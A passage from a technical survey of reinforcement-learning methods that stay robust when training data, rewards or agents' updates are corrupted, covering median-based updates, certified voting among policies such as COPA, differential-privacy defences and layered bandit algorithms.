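The √(MT) term is the sampling error we would expect if the agents pooled all their samples and none were corrupt. The √ε term is the damage from the corrupt agents. Of the exponent of 2.5 on 1/(1−γ), 1 comes from the range of the values, 1 from the accumulation of errors over updates, and 0.5 from the number of epochs, which has to grow as 1/(1−γ) and so leaves fewer samples for each epoch.

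More data reduces the error from corruption here because the honest agents receive no corrupted samples. In the earlier analysis of median-of-means, more data did not reduce the √ε error for a fixed corruption fraction. An honest agent's report is an average over L samples, so its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√L. If that is 0.1 after 100 samples, it is 0.01 after 10,000. Longer epochs therefore bring the honest reports closer together, and a minority of false reports can move the median only within the range of the honest ones. For L to grow, the server must update rarely. The number of epochs grows only with the logarithm of MT, so L grows almost in proportion to T. If the agents reported after every sample, L would stay at 1 and the damage from false reports would not shrink.

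Adding more agents reduces the error only up to a point if the attacker controls the same share of them. With 1,000 agents, 1% of them corrupt, and constants left out, the corruption term is 0.1/√T and the sampling term is 0.03/√T. An honest agent working alone has an error of about 1/√T, so cooperation reduces the error by a factor of 10 at most, however many agents join.

The theorem's constants are large, however. It holds only if ε is below 1/16 (6.25%) and there are enough agents. Maity and Mitra tested the algorithm on a small grid world with 10 states and 5 actions over 25,000 steps. For a problem of that size and their δ of 5%, the theorem requires about 1,300 agents even if none is corrupt. The tests had at most 1,000 agents, 10% of them corrupt, and the formula for the number of buckets would give about 1,450, more than the number of agents. The algorithm still came close to the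 correct values, and closer with more agents, so it can work under conditions the proof does not cover.

But the attack in these tests was crude. Each corrupt agent added 10,000 to its reports, in an environment where no true value exceeds 2. With 1% of agents corrupt, a server that averages the reports is off by 100 at each update and by 200 in the end. A median easily rejects such extreme values, so reports near the edge of the honest range would be a harder test.

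Real agents rarely have a simulator that shows them every state equally often. In *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues study agents that explore separately and may collect very different amounts of data. "Byzantine" usually describes participants that may send anything and may collude. The researchers designed a robust estimator for batches of unequal size and used it inside the value updates. The offline version biases its estimates downward to be cautious about poorly covered actions, and the online version biases them upward to encourage exploration. They proved that both versions need close to the smallest possible number of samples.

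### When any sample may be corrupt

Suppose 1,000 agents have 10,000 samples each, and 1% of all samples are corrupt. If ten agents hold all the corrupt samples, the other 990 are clean. If the corrupt samples are spread evenly, every agent has about 100 of them and none is clean. A median over agents then has no clean majority, and longer epochs don't help because the corrupt samples increase in proportion to the clean ones.

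Two other algorithms by the same researchers deal with this case for a single learner. They use the Huber corruption model, in which each sample is corrupted independently with a fixed probability and the attacker chooses only the replacement. The learner sees one state-action pair per step, as it would in practice, so some pairs appear much less often than others.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, introduced Robust Async-Q for corrupted rewards. It keeps a list of all the rewards seen for each pair. After every step, it computes a trimmed mean of the list for the current pair, and uses that instead of the latest reward to update one entry of the table. Trimmed means occasionally fail badly, so the algorithm also sets a limit on plausible estimates and replaces any estimate beyond it with zero. The limit tightens as data accumulates.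 (A variant for rewards of unknown size uses a limit that grows with time.)

The error has a part that shrinks roughly as 1/√T and a part that remains, of order

$$\frac{\tilde\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\lambda_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

where σ̃ bounds the size and spread of the honest rewards, and λ_min is the share of steps in which the least-visited pair comes up. With 4,000 pairs, λ_min is at most 1/4,000, so this bound is at least 4,000 times larger than it would be without that factor.

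When honest rewards are noisy, some permanent error is unavoidable, for the same reason as in estimating a single mean. Maity and Mitra constructed two environments whose rewards look identical after corruption but whose correct values differ by on the order of σ√ε/(1−γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest rewards. This limit applies even to a learner that sees every pair at every step. If a pair's honest reward is always the same number and fewer than half of its samples are corrupt, the median of the samples equals that number, and no permanent error remains.

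The lower bound does not contain λ_min, which left open whether rare visits make corruption worse. Maity and Mitra's batching algorithm, BR-Async-Q, shows that they need not. It divides the stream into epochs and keeps the table fixed during each one. For every pair, it collects the observed rewards and the values that the fixed table assigns to the observed next states. At the end of the epoch, it computes a trimmed mean of the rewards. The next-state values have a known range, so it only needs to clip them to that range and average them. It then updates the whole table at once. If each epoch is long enough to contain sufficient samples of every pair, every entry's error shrinks by the same factor at each update, however rarely its pair comes up.

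The permanent error is now of order

$$\max\left(\frac{\tilde\sigma\,\varepsilon_{\text{state}}}{(1-\gamma)^2},\ \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where the two values of ε are the probabilities that a next state or a reward is corrupt. For rewards alone, this matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. False next states have the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) because a single one can be wrong by the value of an entire future. Leaving out constants and the scale of the rewards, corruption of 1% in each gives 1 for both terms at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the next states contribute 100 and the rewards only 10, so a learner with a long horizon has more to fear from false transitions.

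Rare visits still slow learning, because the part of the error that shrinks is proportional to 1/√(λ_min T). The protection of rare pairs also depends on the coin choosing samples at random. Suppose a pair comes up 250 times in a million steps. With ε = 1%, the coin corrupts two or three of those samples on average. An attacker that can choose when to corrupt samples could use the same total of 10,000 corruptions to replace all 250, and no estimator could then recover the pair's value. Many of the attackers described earlier can choose when to corrupt samples.

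Maity and Mitra tested BR-Async-Q on a grid world with 100 states and 40 actions. They replaced corrupt rewards with −1,000,000 or less and corrupt next states with random ones. Ordinary Q-learning failed, while BR-Async-Q settled near the correct values. As with Robust Fed-Q, the tests fell far short of the conditions the theory requires. For 4,000 state-action pairs and δ = 5%, the theory requires epochs of about two million steps, but when Maity and Mitra compared epoch lengths, they used 1,000 to 10,000 steps. In an epoch of 1,000 steps, at least three quarters of the pairs never come up.

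### Gradients and network parameters

Larger problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network can represent the policy instead. A policy-gradient method adjusts the network's parameters along the gradient, the direction that should increase expected reward. If many agents each send a gradient to a server, the server has to combine long vectors rather than single numbers.

*MMPG*, by Cao and Lai, uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. It tolerates any number of corrupt agents below half, even if the attacker corrupts different agents at each step. But the guarantee weakens as the attacker's share grows. If all the honest gradients lie within a distance r of the true one, the geometric median lies within 2.25r of it when 10% of the agents are corrupt, and within 6r when 40% are. Cao and Lai proved that training approaches a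 point where the true gradient is small, up to an error that depends on the noise in the honest gradients, but this point may not be the best policy.

In a test on a navigation task with five agents, two of which sent either reversed or random gradients, ordinary summing failed, while the geometric median continued to improve the reward. However, the proof requires each honest agent's gradient, suitably scaled, to be close to that of the whole group, and each agent in this task had its own destination. When honest agents have different goals, a median may neglect some of those goals.

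Other rules take less computation. *When to Intervene?* (2026) compares attacks on several of them, including a separate median for each parameter, and FedPG-BR, which discards gradients far from a robust reference point and averages the rest.

Robust gradients can also help when the policy changes the environment, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The system must then retrain repeatedly on data influenced by its earlier policies. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, used a robust gradient estimate in each round of retraining. They proved that the policy approaches a stable one, with a remaining error proportional to √ε.

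Agents can also exchange network parameters directly with their neighbours, without a server. In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues let each agent adopt the medoid of its own and its neighbours' parameters. The medoid is the parameter vector with the smallest total distance to the others, so it is always some agent's actual network, unlike a median taken parameter by parameter. The soft-medoid is a weighted average that gives very little weight to vectors far from the rest.

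If healthy agents outnumber attacked ones in a neighbourhood, the result stays finite even when the false parameters are infinitely large. This guarantee is weak because a network with moderate parameters can still behave badly. Bhowmick and colleagues proved that the agents' learning converges only when there is no attack.

The experiments used eight agents learning simulated control tasks. The attacker altered the parameters that one agent sent to one neighbour, to steer that neighbour gradually towards a harmful policy. The soft-medoid earned the highest average reward both without an attack and under attacks designed against averages and medians. But four of the eight agents had only one neighbour, so if that neighbour was corrupt, there was no uncorrupted majority. The agents also passed on what they had learned after every update, so the false parameters could spread from the targeted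 agent to three more.

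## Voting among policies trained on separate data

Taking medians inside the learning updates requires access to an algorithm's intermediate estimates. A simpler approach is to train a complete policy on each block of data, using any algorithm, and combine only the actions the policies choose. However, actions are harder to combine than numbers.

### Why policies have no natural median

Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle, and steering is a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Some policies steer at −1 and others at 1, both of which are safe. Their average is 0, which drives the car into the obstacle. Averaging the parameters of the policies' neural networks is no safer, because two networks can behave identically with very different parameters.

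The median has a similar problem. Suppose two of five policies steer at −1, two steer at 1, and an attacker has corrupted the fifth to steer at 0. A majority of the policies are clean and the median, 0, lies within the range of their actions, but steering at 0 hits the obstacle. Any value between two good estimates of a click rate is also a good estimate, which isn't true of actions.

A median can still work when the proposed actions are close together. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) studied robot policies that plan several steps ahead each time they receive camera images, so several plans cover each step. The usual rule averages the planned actions, but Jiang took the median of each coordinate. When an attacker corrupted three of every seven observations in a simulated task of moving a can into a bin, the median raised the success rate from 33.5% to 67.5%. In a milder version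 of the attack, the median action matched one of the planned actions in only 0.03% of the affected steps, although it was usually close to one of them. These plans all came from a single policy, and the attack changed the policy's observations rather than its training data. Policies trained on separate data may propose actions that are much further apart.

If the possible actions form a short list, such as left, straight and right, the policies can vote. In the example, left and right get two votes each and straight gets one, so the car avoids the obstacle however the tie is broken. The winning action is always one that at least one policy chose.

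### How a vote can fail on clean data

The policies vote on each action separately, but the reward often depends on the combination of actions. Suppose a task has three steps and two actions, a and b, and gives a reward of 1 if b is chosen at least once and 0 otherwise. Three policies choose (b,a,a), (a,b,a) and (a,a,b), so each would receive a reward of 1 on its own. At every step, two of the three vote for a. The majority vote therefore produces (a,a,a), which receives 0 even though no data was poisoned.

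This happens because the vote leads to states that the individual policies would never reach on their own. The first policy plays a at the second and third steps because, when it acts alone, it has already played b. If every policy chose the best action in every state, all three would play b at the last step if the vote had not yet chosen it, and the vote would earn 1. More generally, a vote among policies that choose an optimal action in every state is also optimal. But a policy trained on a small block of logged data may have had few examples of the states that the other policies' choices lead to.

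A clean majority is also not enough if the clean policies disagree, because the vote's robustness depends on how far the winning action is ahead of the others. If seven of ten policies are clean and split 2, 2, 2 and 1 among four good actions, the three corrupted policies can win the vote by all choosing the same bad action.

### Turning the lead into a certificate

Researchers first worked out how much poisoning a vote can withstand in classification, where models assign labels to inputs such as images. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training samples into blocks using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample's contents into a number. With 50 blocks, the remainder when this number is divided by 50 determines the sample's block. The method trains one classifier on each block and outputs the label with the most votes.

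Because a sample's block depends only on its own contents, adding or removing one sample changes one block, and so at most one vote. If the blocks depended on the order of the samples instead, removing the first sample could move all the others into different blocks and change every classifier. (Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged block always produces the same classifier.)

One changed vote reduces the winner's lead over the runner-up by at most two, since the winner can lose a vote that the runner-up gains. A lead of 40 votes therefore withstands 20 changes, or 19 if ties go to the runner-up. This bound is a certificate that the user can compute from the vote counts alone, without knowing the corruption fraction. It holds even if the attacker knows the hash function.

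Bagging trains each classifier on a random subsample instead. Jia, Cao and Gong derived a certificate for this version. If each subsample consists of k draws with replacement from n samples, and the attacker replaces r of the n, a subsample contains none of the replacements with probability (1−r/n)^k. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of all possible subsamples that would vote for the winner and the runner-up. The winner is safe if

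$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^k\right].$$

Suppose there are 10,000 samples and the vote is 90% to 10%. With 50 hashed blocks of about 200 samples, the lead is 45 to 5. The vote withstands 20 additions or removals, but only ten replacements if each one affects two blocks. With random subsamples of 200, the formula allows 25 replacements. As with medians, this advantage depends on the attacker committing to the changes before the subsamples are drawn. The user must also estimate p₁ and p₂ from a limited number of classifiers, which shrinks the certificate and leaves some chance that it is wrong.

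### COPA and its three voting rules

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, extended the hashing method to offline reinforcement learning. Their method hashes whole trajectories into blocks and trains one policy on each block. During a new run, every policy sees the current state and votes for an action. The votes can be combined in three ways:

- **PARL** (Per-State Partition Aggregation) picks the action with the most votes in the current state.
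- **TPARL** (Temporal Partition Aggregation) adds up the votes from the last W states and picks the action with the highest total.
- **DPARL** (Dynamic Temporal Partition Aggregation) does the same but chooses a new W at every step, up to a maximum, so that the average lead per state is as large as possible.

For PARL, the number of changes m that the chosen action a can withstand is

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{a' \neq a}\left(n_{a'} + \mathbf{1}[a' < a]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

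where n_a is the number of votes for a. The term **1**[a′ < a] equals 1 if the rival a′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 policies vote on how to cross a road: 30 for going forward, 14 for waiting and 6 for going back. If forward wins ties, m = (30 − 14)/2 = 8. Switching eight votes from forward to waiting would tie them at 22 each, and forward would still win. If waiting won ties, m would be 7.

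Adding or removing a trajectory counts as one change. Replacing one counts as two, because the original leaves one block and the replacement may land in another. A certificate of 8 therefore covers eight additions or removals, but only four replacements. This count can overstate the effect of a replacement. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the hash depended only on the states, for example by summing all the pixel values in a game's frames. If an attacker falsifies only the rewards in a trajectory, it stays in the same block and affects one policy, so the vote would withstand eight such replacements.

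The certificate guarantees that poisoning would not change the action, but the action may still be a bad one. The certificate also means that if the log in use already contains up to eight changes, policies trained on the original log would have chosen the same action in that state.

TPARL and DPARL are meant to help in states where the vote is close and a mistake has serious consequences. In the video game Pong, for example, one wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the point. Adding votes from earlier states can increase the winning action's lead if neighbouring states usually require the same action.

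Wu and colleagues illustrate this with six policies and two actions. In the current state, each action gets three votes. PARL picks the first action because it wins ties, but changing one policy could reverse the result, so m = 0.

Over the last seven states, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6. An attacker who takes over a policy that always voted for the first action can switch all seven of its votes, which reduces the lead by 14. Two such policies reduce the lead from 30 to 2, and a third reverses it. TPARL with W = 7 therefore has m = 2.

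DPARL with a maximum window of eight states has only m = 1. Before the attack, it uses the full window because the average lead is largest there. After the attacker takes over two policies, the first action is ahead by four votes over the eight states, an average of 0.5 per state. In the current state alone, the second action leads by 5 to 1, so DPARL switches to a window of one state and picks the second action. Because DPARL chooses its window from the votes, the attacker can also change the outcome by changing the window.

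### Certifying the total reward

A certificate for an action applies to one state. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 actions in a run can withstand ten changes, but the remaining one can withstand none. An attacker who changes one trajectory might alter that action and send the run into states that the original run never visited, where the other 999 certificates do not apply.

To certify the total reward, COPA searches through the runs that an attacker could cause. For a given number of changes, it finds all the actions that could win the vote in the current state. It follows each action to the next state and repeats this until the run ends. The lowest total reward among these runs is the guaranteed minimum. The search starts with zero changes, which allow only one run, then moves to the next number of changes that makes a new action possible. If rewards cannot be negative, it can skip the rest of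 any run that has already earned as much as the worst complete run found so far.

Comparing each action with the leader alone would make the list of possible actions too long. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes, and the attacker can change five votes. That comparison would list the third action, because it is nine votes behind the leader and each switched vote can close the gap by two. But five changes can give the third action at most six votes. If it loses ties, it can win with six only if both rivals fall to five, which takes five votes from the first action and four from the second, or nine changes in all. COPA's rule for PARL accounts for this and lists exactly the actions that some attack could produce.

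The guaranteed minimum can be lower than any real attack could achieve. An attacker who has corrupted five blocks has the same five corrupted policies throughout the run, but the search allows the set of five to change from state to state.

For TPARL, finding the exact list of possible actions is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. Checking whether an attacker can change the winning action at all is easy, because each rival can be compared with the winner separately. Checking whether the attacker can force a particular action is harder, because that action has to beat all its rivals at once, and each policy the attacker takes over may remove votes from a different set of them. Wu and colleagues proved NP-completeness using the set cover problem, which asks whether a limited number of sets can together include every item on a list. For TPARL, COPA uses a list that may also include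 impossible actions, so its guarantee is valid but may be lower than necessary. The list for DPARL may also be too long, and Wu and colleagues left open whether an exact one can be computed efficiently.

The search requires a limited set of actions and an environment where the same action in the same state always has the same result. An advertising platform does not meet the second condition, because one visitor may click on an ad and the next may not. Wu and colleagues suggest sampling the likely next states in such cases, which would give a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

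The number of possible runs can also grow exponentially. If the attacker can choose between two actions in 20 states along each run, more than a million runs are possible. Wu and colleagues therefore certified the total reward only for the first 400 steps of the game Freeway and the first 75 steps of Breakout. In runs this short, the PARL policies scored just 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout without poisoning.

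### COPA's results in 2022

Wu and colleagues tested COPA on Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road; Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks; and Highway, a driving simulator. They trained the policies with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and with QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average. They used 30 or 50 blocks, and also 100 for Highway.

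The table gives the results for DQN with 50 blocks. TPARL used a window of four states, and DPARL used a window of at most five. The certified size is the average number of changes an action could withstand.

| Game | Result | One policy, all data | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Clean reward | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Freeway | Certified size | none | 16.78 | 17.16 | 16.88 |
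| Breakout | Clean reward | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
| Breakout | Certified size | none | 2.07 | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Highway | Clean reward | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |
| Highway | Certified size | none | 7.16 | 6.27 | 6.32 |

In Freeway, all three rules kept nearly all of the reward. The player goes forward most of the time, so votes from earlier states are usually still relevant. In Breakout and Highway, the right action changes often, and using old votes lowered the reward. In Highway, PARL changed its action in 56% of the steps and TPARL in only 26%, and TPARL earned less than half as much reward. In both games, TPARL and DPARL had smaller certificates than PARL on average, so using old votes did not improve protection either.

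Even PARL lost more than a third of the reward in Breakout, although rewards there varied so much between runs that the size of the loss is uncertain. Each policy trained on only a fiftieth of the data, which may have lowered the reward as much as the voting did.

PARL's average certificate was larger with 50 blocks than with 30, at 16.78 compared with 9.90 in Freeway and 7.16 compared with 4.38 in Highway. QR-DQN and C51 often did somewhat better than DQN, but results differed much more between games than between these algorithms. For total reward, too, 50 blocks gave stronger guarantees than 30, and Freeway could tolerate more poisoning than the other games.

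A vote among 50 policies cannot withstand changes to more than 25 trajectories, however much data there is. The Freeway dataset had 121,892 trajectories, so 25 is 0.02% of it. Certifying an action against changes to 1% of the trajectories would take at least 2,438 policies, each trained on about 50 trajectories, and they would all have to agree. Wu and colleagues note that Deep Partition Aggregation, by comparison, could certify labels on a dataset of traffic signs against changes to 20 images, or 0.05%.

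Consulting many policies also takes longer. One run of Freeway took 2.5 seconds with a single policy and 79 seconds with DPARL using 50 policies.

### Limiting the influence of each trajectory

Vote certificates assume that one corrupted trajectory can completely control the policy trained on its block. Liu and colleagues instead limited any trajectory's influence on training. Their multi-level defence uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of a randomised computation.

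For each training update, Liu and colleagues' algorithm computes the change to the network that each sampled trajectory would cause and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then averages the changes and adds random noise. If the noise is large compared with the influence of one trajectory, training gives similar results with or without that trajectory. (A second version limits the influence of single transitions.) They trained 50 policies this way, each with different noise. The policies do not need separate blocks of data, and the defence can work even if every policy has trained on poisoned data.

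In the standard form of differential privacy, poisoning can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^κ, apart from a small extra probability β. Suppose the total reward always lies between 0 and b, and let J be the expected reward after training on clean data. The expected reward after training on poisoned data, J′, then satisfies

$$J' \ge e^{-\kappa}(J - b\beta).$$

The value of κ grows with the number of poisoned trajectories. For example, if β is zero and each poisoned trajectory adds at most 0.01 to κ, then 69 of them add at most 0.69. Since e^(−0.69) is about 0.5, the policy keeps at least half of its expected reward.

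This guarantee requires no search or vote counting, so it also covers random environments and continuous actions such as steering. However, it applies to the average over training noise, and an individual policy may do worse. Liu and colleagues estimated J from 500 test runs, which gave them 99.9% confidence in the bound.

The certificate for a single action comes from a vote among the 50 policies and an estimate of how far poisoning could change each action's share of the votes. The result depends heavily on how one calculates the privacy limit. In Freeway with DQN and medium noise, the standard definition of differential privacy certified an action against an average of 0.7 poisoned trajectories. Rényi differential privacy, which gives a tighter limit when training consists of many noisy updates, raised the average to 58.7.

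#### Comparing 7% with 0.008%

According to Liu and colleagues, their method guarantees that reward in Freeway falls by no more than 50% when up to 7.17% of the trajectories are poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, so the 900-fold difference between them is not a direct measure of improvement.

Liu and colleagues used a Freeway dataset of 976 trajectories, 7.17% of which is 70. COPA's figure of 0.008% would be less than a tenth of one trajectory in that dataset, so it almost certainly refers to COPA's original dataset of 121,892 trajectories, where it is about ten. In absolute numbers, the improvement is from about ten trajectories to 70.

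Even this sevenfold difference compares two different kinds of guarantee. COPA's holds with certainty but covers only a single run of 400 steps without randomness, while the newer one covers the expected reward over full-length games and holds with high confidence. Liu and colleagues also count a replaced trajectory as one change, while COPA counts it as two.

For single actions, Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They ran PARL with 50 blocks on their own datasets and chose a noise level that gave their method a similar clean reward. With DQN, the results were:

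| Game | Method | Clean reward | Average certified size (trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | COPA (PARL) | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | COPA (PARL) | 325.7 | 6.6 |

The new method was almost six times better in Freeway but only slightly better in Breakout. The largest certificates in Breakout differed more, at 99 trajectories for the new method and 25 for COPA, so the new method gave very strong protection to some actions and little to many others.

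The protection reduces clean reward. Without noise, DQN earned 20.1 in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout, so the noise used in the table reduced its reward by about 17% in both games. More noise gives larger certificates but can reduce reward much further. At the highest level tested in Breakout, C51's reward fell from 389.3 to 102.7.

Liu and colleagues also tested their defence against actual attacks in Half Cheetah, a simulated running task with continuous actions. The defended policies earned 87.0 on clean data. When the attacker reversed the sign of the rewards in 10% of the trajectories, the policies earned 68.5, well above the guaranteed minimum of 48.8. With 20% reversed, they earned 61.0, compared with a guarantee of 23.2. These attacks were not designed to defeat this defence, so a stronger attack might push the reward closer to the guaranteed minimum.

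### Voting among groups of agents

In federated learning, where agents send updates to a server, the data is already divided. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) splits the agents into groups by hashing their IDs. Each group trains its own policy, combining its members' updates with a rule such as a median, a trimmed mean or FedPG-BR, which discards suspicious updates. When the system has to act, each group's policy proposes an action. The system takes a vote if the actions are discrete, or the geometric median of the proposals if they are continuous.

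The guarantee for votes is the same as for PARL, except that it covers a number of malicious agents instead of a number of changed trajectories. Each agent belongs to only one group, so it can change only one vote. If there are five groups and all agree, two malicious agents cannot change the action.

For continuous actions, Fang and colleagues proved a limit on how far an attack can move the chosen action. Let G be the number of groups and q the number of malicious agents, with q less than G/2. Let w be the largest distance between any group's proposed action and the chosen action before the attack. The attack can then move the chosen action by at most

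$$\frac{2w(G-q)}{G-2q}.$$

With five groups, the limit is about 2.7w for one malicious agent and 6w for two. The limit is useful when the groups nearly agree, because w is then small. If some groups steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, w is large and the limit does not rule out a collision.

Fang and colleagues also designed the Normalized attack. Earlier attacks were designed to move the combined update as far as possible from the honest one, either dimension by dimension or in total distance. The Normalized attack is designed to change the update's direction, which is harder for rules such as FedPG-BR to detect.

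Tests of the defence used 30 agents, nine of them malicious, in five groups. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and a version of the pole task with continuous actions (Inverted Pendulum). In Cart Pole, where the maximum reward is 500, the Normalized attack reduced the reward of a single policy trained with FedPG-BR to 101.4. With five groups, the reward stayed at 500. In Lunar Lander, the same attack reduced the reward of a single policy trained with medians from 219.3 to −33.3. In Inverted Pendulum, agents that acted at random reduced the reward of a single policy trained with trimmed means to 152.7, while the grouped version earned the maximum of 1,000. The grouped version also withstood every attack tested in Cart Pole when 40% of the agents were malicious.

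The theorems do not explain these results, because with five groups they cover at most two malicious agents, and the tests had nine malicious agents. If each group had six agents assigned at random, a group would have only a 9% chance of containing no malicious agent, and in most cases every group would contain at least one. The robust rules inside the groups must therefore have provided much of the protection. When the groups used plain averaging instead, the attacks succeeded despite the vote.

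But using medians or trimmed means within each group was also not enough on its own. Attacks still succeeded in Inverted Pendulum when Fang and colleagues combined the groups' actions with an average or a trimmed mean instead of the geometric median. Five good policies would have chosen similar actions, and averaging those should have done little harm. The attacks had therefore probably ruined some groups' policies, and the geometric median kept those policies from controlling the pole.

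## Learners sampled at different rates when the corruption level is unknown

Medians and votes fail once most of the base learners have received corrupted data. The 2018 bandit algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues can work even then. It relies on a learner that it uses rarely and at random, so most of the corruption falls in rounds when this learner is not used.

### A fast learner and a slow one

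Suppose first that the platform knows that the corruption level is either zero or at most C, where C adds up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round. Wider confidence intervals would protect it but slow its learning, so Lykouris and colleagues instead run two copies of active arm elimination. Each copy keeps its own averages and its own active set. Every round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm picks the slow learner with probability 1/C, and otherwise the fast one.
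2. It plays the arm in that learner's active set that the learner has played least often.
3. It adds the reward to that learner's average for the arm and to nothing else.
4. If the arm averages are now far enough apart, the learner drops the worse arm. Whenever the slow learner drops an arm, the fast learner must drop it too.

The fast learner uses ordinary confidence intervals. The slow learner's intervals have an extra term of 2 log(8KT/δ)/n, which allows for a small amount of corruption and does not depend on C.

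The fast learner can run out of arms. For example, bots might cause it to drop the best ad, and the slow learner then makes it drop the others. The algorithm then plays any arm that the slow learner has not dropped.

### How much corruption reaches the slow learner

Each unit of corruption reaches the slow learner with probability 1/C, so the learner receives at most one unit on average. In an unlucky run, however, it could receive more and permanently drop the best arm. Lykouris and colleagues proved that, with probability 1−δ, the slow learner receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units. For δ = 1%, this bound is 7.6 units, whether C is 100 or 100,000.

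If an attacker fully corrupts 100 rounds chosen in advance and C is 100, the slow learner is sampled in none of them 37% of the time, and in more than four only 0.3% of the time. The proof also has to cover an attacker who watches the run and adjusts. For each round, it subtracts the expected corruption, given everything that has happened so far, from the corruption that reaches the slow learner. This difference is zero on average whatever the attacker does, so the attacker gains nothing by timing the corruption based on earlier rounds.

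The total variance of the differences is at most 2, because a change of size c, which is at most 1, adds at most 2c/C to it, and the changes add up to at most C. A standard inequality then limits the sum of the differences to ln(1/δ) + 2(e−2), or about ln(1/δ) + 1.44. Rounding 1.44 up to 2 and adding 1 for the expected amount gives ln(1/δ) + 3.

### A layer for every corruption level

When the corruption level C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log₂ T learners, called layers. It picks layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ and gives the small remaining probability to layer 1. In a run of a million page views, there are 20 layers, and the number of views each handles falls from half the total at layer 1 to about one on average at layer 20. For any C, every layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C is exposed to at most one unit of corruption on average.

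All layers use the same interval width,

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{L}{n}} + \frac{L}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{4KT\log T}{\delta}.$$

In the earlier example with two ads, A has a click rate of 50% and B has one of 30%. With a million page views and δ = 1%, L is about 23.5. If the observed averages equal the true click rates, a layer drops B after showing each ad about 2,800 times. A learner that handled every page view would need 5,600 page views for this, and a layer needs 2^ℓ times as many. For C = 100 corrupted rounds, this gives:

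| Layer | Share of rounds | Corrupted rounds met, on average | Page views until it drops B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 50 | 11,200 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 6.25 | 90,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 0.78 | 717,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.10 | 5.7 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0001 | 5.9 billion |

Layer 7 is the first to receive less than one corrupted round on average. But it receives only one round in 128, so it takes about 128 times as long to remove a bad arm as a learner that receives every round.

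### Supervision instead of a median

When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers must drop it too, but slower layers may keep it. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the algorithm plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has any.

This rule can find the better ad even when most layers are wrong. Suppose a run has a trillion rounds and therefore 40 layers, and the attacker corrupts three million rounds. Layers 1 to 21 may all have dropped ad A, the better one, and a vote or a median would follow them because they are a majority. Layer 22 samples less than one corrupted round on average and drops ad B after about 38 billion rounds, or 4% of the run. Layers 1 to 21 must then drop B too, which leaves them with no ads, so the algorithm shows A from layer 22's active set.

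One sufficiently robust layer is enough to remove a bad arm. If an attacker could corrupt the slowest layers, a single one of them could make all the others drop the best arm. The sampling rates prevent this because each layer receives less corruption on average than the faster layers below it.

### The bot attack again

Without layers, 160 bot visits were enough to make the learner drop A, which lost about 200,000 clicks. The bots need about 700 visits to make layer 1 drop A, because it handles only half of the visits and has wider intervals.

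Suppose the bots make those visits at the start and then stop. Layer 1 drops A and shows only B. Layer 2 has received half as many bot visits and still has both ads. If real visitors then click at exactly the expected rates, layer 2 drops B after about 30,000 page views. Layer 1 then has to drop B too, and the algorithm shows A instead. Over the whole run, the platform loses about 7,400 clicks.

The formal guarantee gives a much looser bound for this attack. It relies on layer 10, the first with 2^ℓ above 700, which would need 5.7 million page views to drop B. The proof must cover attacks that mislead every faster layer, although this one does not.

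Without any attack, the layered algorithm loses about 4,700 clicks in this example, while a single learner loses about 400. Slow layers do not learn from fast ones, so each layer has to learn separately that B is worse.

### From the delay to the regret bound

The general bound follows from the same delay. Let ℓ* be the first layer with 2^ℓ* ≥ C, and consider a bad arm whose average reward is Δ below the best. Layer ℓ* has to play this arm about log(KT/δ)/Δ² times before dropping it. The layer may be rotating through K arms, so it needs up to K times as many turns. It gets one turn in 2^ℓ* rounds, which is fewer than 2C, so the bad arm survives for at most about

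$$2KC\,\frac{\log(KT/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

rounds. In the worst case, the faster layers have dropped everything else and play this arm in nearly all of those rounds. Each play costs Δ, so the loss is of order KC log(KT/δ)/Δ. A further logarithm covers unlucky runs in which layer ℓ* waits unusually long for its turns.

Layer ℓ* and the slower layers each add a loss of order log(KT/δ)/Δ, and there are at most log T of them. Adding everything up over the bad arms gives the bound that Lykouris and colleagues proved, which holds with probability 1−δ:

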